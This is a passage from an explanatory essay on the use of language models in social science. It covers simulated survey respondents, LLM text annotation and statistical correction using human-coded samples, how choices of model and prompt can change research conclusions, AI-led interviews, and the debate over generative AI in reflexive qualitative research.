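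The model is also not a theory in the sense of an explanation. Economists disagree about whether schooling raises pay through skills or signalling, and a language model has trained on what both sides have written. If prompted to answer as a hiring manager, it can give a fluent account of either explanation. That account may suggest what to ask real hiring managers, but unlike their testimony, it is not evidence about why they turn down applicants. The model does depend on domain theory, because the text it was trained on is full of people's beliefs about society. Termine and colleagues call this theory-infection, a term that fits language models even better than it fits brain scans.

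In a third description, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are best understood as a cultural and social technology, like writing, markets or bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, and an official statistic summarizes many lives in one number. Both are useful even though they leave out a great deal. On this account, a language model summarizes what people have written, which would explain why the models do best on questions that pollsters ask constantly and worst on populations that seldom appear in the text.

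One objection to calling a model a summary of old text is that a summary should fail on new events, but simulations sometimes succeed on them. Evans, with Austin Kozlowski and Hyunku Kwon, asked GPT-3, whose training text ended in 2019, to answer as liberals and as conservatives about masks, lockdowns and vaccine mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 84% of cases, it reproduced the partisan differences that surveys later found. But Americans had been arguing about government mandates for decades, so an old pattern was enough to predict opinions on a new subject. The model can still be called a summary, provided that a summary can include patterns as well as statements. That description would be harder to defend if a model regularly forecast reversals, such as two parties changing sides on an issue.

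The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett are more worried about the researchers. They argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools can give scientists illusions of understanding, even when the tools work as intended. Scientists may mistake accurate predictions for explanations, study only the questions that the tools can handle, and forget that the tools reflect a point of view. Bickley sees the first danger in the survey experiments, where the models ranked effects well but didn't reliably estimate their sizes or explain why one message worked better than another.

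Breiman's answer to Efron, that accuracy can matter more than clarity, is a fair defence of using simulations to forecast, but it does not address the worry about which questions get asked. Messeri and Crockett based their argument on what is known about how people reason, and had no measurements of how scientists who use simulated respondents behave. The pattern in the 2026 polls makes the worry more plausible, because a researcher who found a simulation accurate on presidential approval would have learned very little about its accuracy on a subject that pollsters have neglected.

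Interpretive sociologists disagree about the value of simulating people with language models. *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* (Marres, 2026) introduces a debate in which Petter Törnberg and Justus Uitermark argue that simulations made of language could force researchers who look for laws of society to deal with meaning, which their earlier methods let them avoid. Blumer complained that a variable leaves out how people interpret events, and a language model does at least produce interpretations. Carrie Friese replies that interpretation depends on attention to a particular place and to the bodies and feelings of the people in it, and that automated methods remove most of this attention. Hennessey's interview supports Friese, because the fights with her mother were missing from the survey record, and no simulation built from that record could have reported them.

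### What would justify each use

A simulation used to draft hypotheses needs little validation, because a study of real people will test the hypotheses afterwards. The main risk is that the hypotheses will cover too narrow a range, since the models draw on similar text and make similar errors. A few conversations with people outside the usual samples would reduce this risk with little effort.

Using a model to pilot an experiment requires more evidence. A researcher choosing among ten vaccination messages, for example, needs evidence that the same model has ranked similar messages correctly in past experiments, preferably ones run after its training ended. GPT-4's record on American survey experiments provides such evidence, but only for that model and for text shown to Americans. Researchers should not use the simulation to decide how large the experiment should be, because simulated effects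 have ranged from about two to about eight times the real ones. Bickley notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

The best-supported use of AI models is to supplement a survey, because the real answers limit the model's errors. Bang and colleagues compared ways of using 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and averaging in the best model's predictions was worth 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half of the questions, and simulating their answers to the other half with their real answers in the prompt, was worth 72. Where the same question had been asked a few weeks earlier, the old result alone was worth 286, so a pollster should look for an earlier result before running a simulation. Statisticians have also developed ways to correct a model's answers with a smaller set of human ones.

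Replacing a survey with a model would require testing the same model and prompt on similar questions from recent surveys of the same population. Even a model that is very accurate on average can still be far off on an individual question. The best model's worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its squared error, and agreement with another model does not show which questions those are. A government that wants to know whether the public will accept a new tax needs an accurate answer to that one question. To decide whether past questions are similar enough, it needs to know what the tax means to the people who would pay it. If people have hardly discussed the tax yet, the model's training text does not contain that knowledge.

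## Whether AI-made labels and interviews can serve as data

A simulated respondent's answers come from a model, but researchers also use language models to collect and analyze what real people say and write. Some have a model sort speeches, posts or interview transcripts into categories and then count the items in each. Others have a model interview people.

### From a text to a number

Suppose a political scientist has 10,000 parliamentary speeches on immigration and wants to know whether one party presents immigrants as a threat more often than another. She first writes a definition of "presents as a threat", with rules for awkward cases such as a speaker who quotes an opponent. Social scientists call this a codebook, and they have long trained students to read each text and use the codebook to label it 1 or 0. To use a language model instead, she puts the definition and a speech into a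 prompt and asks for one of two labels. The model produces the most likely continuation, and a short program turns that into a 1 or a 0. She then regresses the labels on the speaker's party, as if she had read the speeches herself.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests that social scientists think of the model as an "expanded logistic regression" trained on internet text. The comparison is helpful, but unlike a logistic regression, a language model takes a written prompt, and each new wording in effect makes a new classifier. The researcher also chooses the model, its settings and how to handle answers that fit neither label.

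Researchers usually check such a classifier by its accuracy, the share of texts that it labels as a careful person would. But the regression also depends on which texts the model gets wrong. If it mislabels a random tenth of each party's speeches, true shares of 30% and 20% will appear as 34% and 26%, and a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. Mistakes that differ by party can even create a gap where none exists. Suppose that both parties present immigrants as a threat in 20% of speeches. One party talks a lot about border control, and the model wrongly marks another 10% of its speeches. The other prefers polite hints, and the model misses half of its threatening speeches. The model is 90% accurate for each party, but its labels give shares of 30% and 10%.

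Julian Ashwin, Aditya Chhabra and Vijayendra Rao found that models' mistakes on transcripts of interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

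### How often the choice of model changes the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest practical test of the problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Each task had human labels, and they dropped the texts on which the human coders disagreed. They had 18 language models label the remaining texts with five to seven versions of the prompt, which gave 13 million labels.

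They also wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. For each, they ran one regression on the human labels and a separate one on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted an AI-based conclusion as wrong if the AI labels showed a significant difference that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

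GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, performed best. It found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Its average error rate across the two kinds of case was 31%. The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, hardly better than random labels at 53%. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

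The rate varied by task, from 5% for recognising jokes to more than 65% for some models on political ideology. Neither good accuracy scores nor strong agreement among the human coders ruled out wrong conclusions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) likewise found that models with similar headline scores can lead researchers to different scientific conclusions.

The 31% needs some care because counting significant results can mislead, as it did with the red-card teams. Baumann and colleagues found that errors were most common near the threshold of significance. Two teams of human coders would also disagree about some of the hypotheses. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and larger and more capable models made fewer errors in this test, so current ones probably do better. But the gains were already slowing. In one model family, going from 8 billion to 70 billion weights cut the error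 rate only from 37% to 32%.

A dishonest researcher could easily have obtained a chosen result. For 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. The number of attempts explains part of this, since ninety independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. But readers of the finished article could not tell how many prompts the researcher had tried. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration is not enough, and proposes that researchers commit to using a model that has not been released yet, so that nobody can have tried prompts on it beforehand.

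### Correcting the model with a small human sample

Statisticians have a better remedy, which is to measure the model's mistakes and subtract them. Suppose that the model marks 30% of the 10,000 speeches as presenting immigrants as a threat. The researcher then draws another 500 speeches at random from the same archive and has both the model and trained people code them. The model marks 31% of these and the people mark 24%. The model therefore overstates the share by about 7 points, and the corrected share is

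$$30 + (24 - 31) = 23\%$$

The researcher could have ignored the model and reported the 24%. The reason for not doing so is precision. Suppose that the model and the people disagree about 9% of the 500 speeches. For each speech, the human code minus the model's is 0 if they agree and 1 or −1 if they do not. These differences average −0.07 and their squares average 0.09, so their variance is $0.09 - 0.07^2$. The 95% margin of error has to allow for chance in both the model's 30% and the correction:

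$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.09 - 0.07^2}{500}} \approx 0.027$$

This is 2.7 percentage points. The 500 human codes alone give a margin of $1.96\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76/500}$, or 3.7 points, and people would have to code about 950 speeches to match the combined estimate. Using the model therefore saves people from coding about 450 speeches. The saving depends on how often the model and the human coders agree. If they disagreed about 20% of the speeches, the corrected estimate would have a margin of 4.0 points, and the researcher would do better to use the human codes alone.

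Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general version of this method in *Science* in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Egami and colleagues worked out a closely related one, design-based supervised learning, for researchers who want to put the labels into a regression. Suppose that the coders take their 500 speeches from among the 10,000. Each speech $i$ then gets a corrected label

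$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the human code, based on the AI label and anything else known about the speech, and $Y_i$ is the human code. $R_i$ is 1 if people coded the speech and 0 if they did not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher chooses it for human coding, in this case 500/10,000, or 0.05. A speech that nobody coded keeps its predicted label. If the prediction is the model's label, a speech that the model marked 1 and a person marked 0 gets $1 + 20 \times (0 - 1) = -19$. That value makes no sense as a label for one speech, but each hand-coded speech represents 20 speeches, and the average of the corrected labels is an unbiased estimate of the average human code.

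Regressing these labels on party would remove the false gap between the parties, apart from sampling error, because the correction works within each party. The method requires only that the researcher choose the speeches for human coding with known, nonzero probabilities. The model need not be accurate, and the researcher need not know why it makes mistakes. As with Fisher's shuffled cups, the guarantee comes from randomization that the researcher controls.

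Researchers disagree somewhat about how much AI labels add once a human sample exists. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, used descriptions of bills in the American Congress that trained people had already sorted into policy areas. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had a model label them all, and revealed the human labels for only 250. The estimates were often badly biased until they were corrected with the human labels. Whichever model or prompt they used, the corrected estimates were close to unbiased and, on average, more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

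Baumann and colleagues found less encouraging results. In their tests, corrections brought false positives down to about the intended level but caused researchers to miss many more real differences than an uncorrected mixture of human and AI labels did. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no AI labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions, though the rate was still about 20%. Judging by the arithmetic above, the two results probably differ because the topic of a bill is fairly easy to recognise, while many of the 37 tasks were hard for the models, and a model that often disagrees with people adds little. A researcher can find out whether a model agrees with people often enough to help by coding the first hundred or so texts by hand.

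### When a model's output is usable

Ludwig and colleagues divide the uses of a language model into prediction and estimation, and set a different condition for each. In prediction, the researcher wants to know whether a text can forecast an outcome, such as whether a bill will pass. For this use, they require that the test texts not overlap with the model's training data in a way that makes the model seem more accurate than it is.

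Researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills and asked it to finish them. It reproduced 344 word for word, which is strong evidence that it had seen them. When told to ignore anything after the bill's date, it still reproduced 330. It also predicted the fate of bills in the House of Representatives correctly 91% of the time, but only 7.4% of these bills passed, so always predicting failure would have done slightly better. Researchers can avoid testing a model on text it has already seen by choosing one with published, fixed weights and using documents written after those weights were released, or by using confidential records that were never online. The tests of simulated respondents that used polls taken after the models were trained also avoided this problem.

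Labelling counts as estimation, because the researcher wants to relate a concept in the texts to something else. For this, the researcher needs a random sample of the texts in which somebody has measured the concept in a way the researcher trusts. Ludwig and colleagues argue that without such a sample, nobody can tell how large the model's errors are or what they are related to. They had five models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts with each model. The labels from some combinations of model and prompt implied that share prices rose after good news, while others implied that they fell. Checking whether several models agree is a poor substitute for the trusted sample, as it was with simulated respondents.

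This condition assumes that a trustworthy measurement exists, at least in principle. The formulas cannot establish that because they treat the human codes as correct, so 23% is the share of speeches that these coders, with this codebook, would have marked. If a speech complains that hospitals cannot cope with new arrivals, one coder may think it presents immigrants as a threat, and another may think it criticises the health budget. If the researcher's codebook does not count such speeches as presenting a threat, the coders might mark 18% of the 500, and the corrected share would be 17%. Both 23% and 17% would have sound margins of error. Choosing between them is a question of construct validity, which more speeches would not answer.

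Coders also make plain mistakes, which *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses. Averaging over many coders deals with lapses of attention, but not with disagreements about what counts as a threat. Baumann and colleagues removed the texts that coders disagreed about from their test, which was reasonable for measuring the models' errors but left out the cases that interpretive researchers care about most.

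Ludwig and colleagues argue that defining a concept as whatever a particular model labels makes the estimate correct by definition but leaves the original question unanswered. They ask what anyone would have learned if 60% of the models and prompts gave a positive relation and 40% a negative one. For unclear concepts, they advise comparing the model's labels with those of experts and studying where they disagree. Geiger and Halfaker did something similar with the Wikipedia bots when they read individual cases before deciding what to count as a fight.

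### AI as the interviewer

An AI-led interview is stronger evidence than a simulated one because a real person gives the answers. The researcher supplies a guide with topics or questions, and the model asks a follow-up or moves on after each answer. The AI interviewer that Park and colleagues used for their thousand interviews also keeps a running summary of what the person has said to help it choose the next question.

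Researchers have rarely compared AI interviewers directly with human ones. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that did so with 41 university students. The students described a time they got help with their studies and a time they needed help but didn't ask for it. They all used the same text chat and knew whether a person or a machine was interviewing them. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts. The AI was a small open model running on the researchers' own computers. It could write follow-up questions but had to keep to the researchers' main questions, whereas some other systems make up their own questions under broad headings.

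The AI and human interviews lasted about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. Nearly all the answers were on topic. Two coders also scored 395 answers for specificity on a scale from 1 to 5. The experiment detected no difference between the AI and human interviews, but it was too small to rule out one of up to three-quarters of a point, which would be large on that scale. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software and an earlier analysis of the pilot, gives averages of 3.8 for the human interviews and 3.5 for the AI ones. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. On the first day, the AI repeated itself and produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and repaired the system.

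Much of the difference in volume probably arose because human interviewers needed time to think of questions and type them. Text chat also removes tone of voice and silence, which good interviewers use, so the result is weak evidence about how AI compares with an expert interviewing someone face to face. It may also understate what AI can do, since the model was far weaker than those available in 2026. An even smaller study in *MimiTalk* (2025), with ten participants, found that human interviews brought out more differences between academic disciplines, while AI interviews produced more orderly themes. Ten people are too few to tell whether the contrast came from the interviewers or from the people interviewed.

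The measures are a harder problem than the sample size. Specific, relevant answers are useful, but the best moments in the Fragile Families interviews came from details no one had thought to ask about, such as the neighbour who got Lola ready for school. A fairer test would give both kinds of transcript to analysts who did not know which was which, and compare what they learned about the subject. It should also check whether people tell a machine different things. Hennessey might have found it easier to describe the fights with her mother to a program that could not be shocked, or she might have seen no point in telling it. Guven and colleagues acknowledge that their students may have behaved differently because they knew who was asking.

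Commercial models usually require researchers to send confidential transcripts to another company. The developer can also change a model halfway through a study, so that different versions interview the early and late participants. Running a fixed model locally, as Guven and colleagues did, solves both problems.

### Measuring meaning or interpreting it

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced grounded theory in 1967 as a way to build explanations from material such as interviews. The researcher labels the material passage by passage, compares the labels and lets categories develop from the data. In *Computational Grounded Theory* (2020), the sociologist Laura Nelson objected that this is slow and hard to reproduce, since even one person rarely labels the same article the same way twice. In Nelson's alternative, a computer first looks for patterns, for example by grouping words that tend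 to occur together. The researcher then closely reads the texts in which a pattern is strong to find out what it means. Finally, the researcher uses further computation to test whether the pattern holds across the whole collection.

With the immigration speeches, the first step might produce a group of words containing "hospital", "queue" and "arrivals". A researcher would then read the speeches to see whether the speakers were blaming immigrants or ministers, and the last step would count how often each happened. This answers the complaint that computers count words without understanding them, because a person interprets the speeches. *Computational grounded theory revisited* (2022) objects to this order, arguing that the method assumes that the computer's groups are natural units of meaning and that a researcher can understand the texts with limited immersion in them. A group of words might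 exist only because one health minister gave many speeches, and a researcher who starts from the computer's groups may miss a theme that the algorithm did not separate.

In *Interpretivism and AI*, Carrie Friese (2026), who trained in grounded theory, disputes Nelson's statement that its aim is to "measure meaning". Strauss saw coding as a way of interpreting what people do, while Glaser saw it as discovering processes that were already there. Friese thinks Nelson's method belongs with the search for measurable regularities and that Nelson should say so. Friese does not object to counting, and has used it to decide which of many academic texts to read closely. But Friese worries that if counting and close reading are both called interpretation, researchers will stop noticing when they have done only one. The worry extends to software because a popular program for coding interviews that drew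 on Strauss's ideas now has AI suggest the codes.

The argument became much sharper in 2025, when 419 researchers from 32 countries opposed using generative AI in methods such as reflexive thematic analysis (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*). In that method, which Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, researchers treat their own background and standpoint as part of the analysis and keep examining how these shape it. According to Glessmer's (2026) summary, the signatories give three reasons: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research is work for humans, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it.

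Several replies appeared within months. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares most of these concerns but denies that they justify a complete ban, and wants to distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions* (this Friese is a different researcher), warn that outright rejection may cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. Nelson, writing with Ibrahim and Voyer in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, answers that generative AI is a varied set of models, many of them open for scholars to adapt, and that these models process context in a way that suits qualitative work. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, report that many qualitative researchers already use general chatbots and apologise for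 it in print. They argue for purpose-built tools that keep data private and record every suggestion.

The signatories are right that if an analysis is by definition one researcher's examined reading, a model's output cannot be one, and better models will not change this. But the letter also rejects uses that this argument does not show to be wrong, such as asking a model for passages that contradict a reading the researcher has already finished. The objection about harm applies to the technology as a whole, and its force depends partly on scale. A small local model uses little energy, though somebody may still have done unpleasant work to clean its training data.

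A stronger reason for caution is that AI suggestions may influence researchers before they have formed their own interpretation. AI agents analysed the red-card data in fewer different ways than people did, and analysts who all start from the same model's codes might also reach similar interpretations. Researchers could test this by giving the same transcripts to two groups of experienced analysts, showing AI-suggested codes to one group from the start and to the other only after they have written an interpretation. If the first group's interpretations were much more alike, and missed things the second group had noticed, researchers would have good reason to keep AI out of the early stages of analysis.
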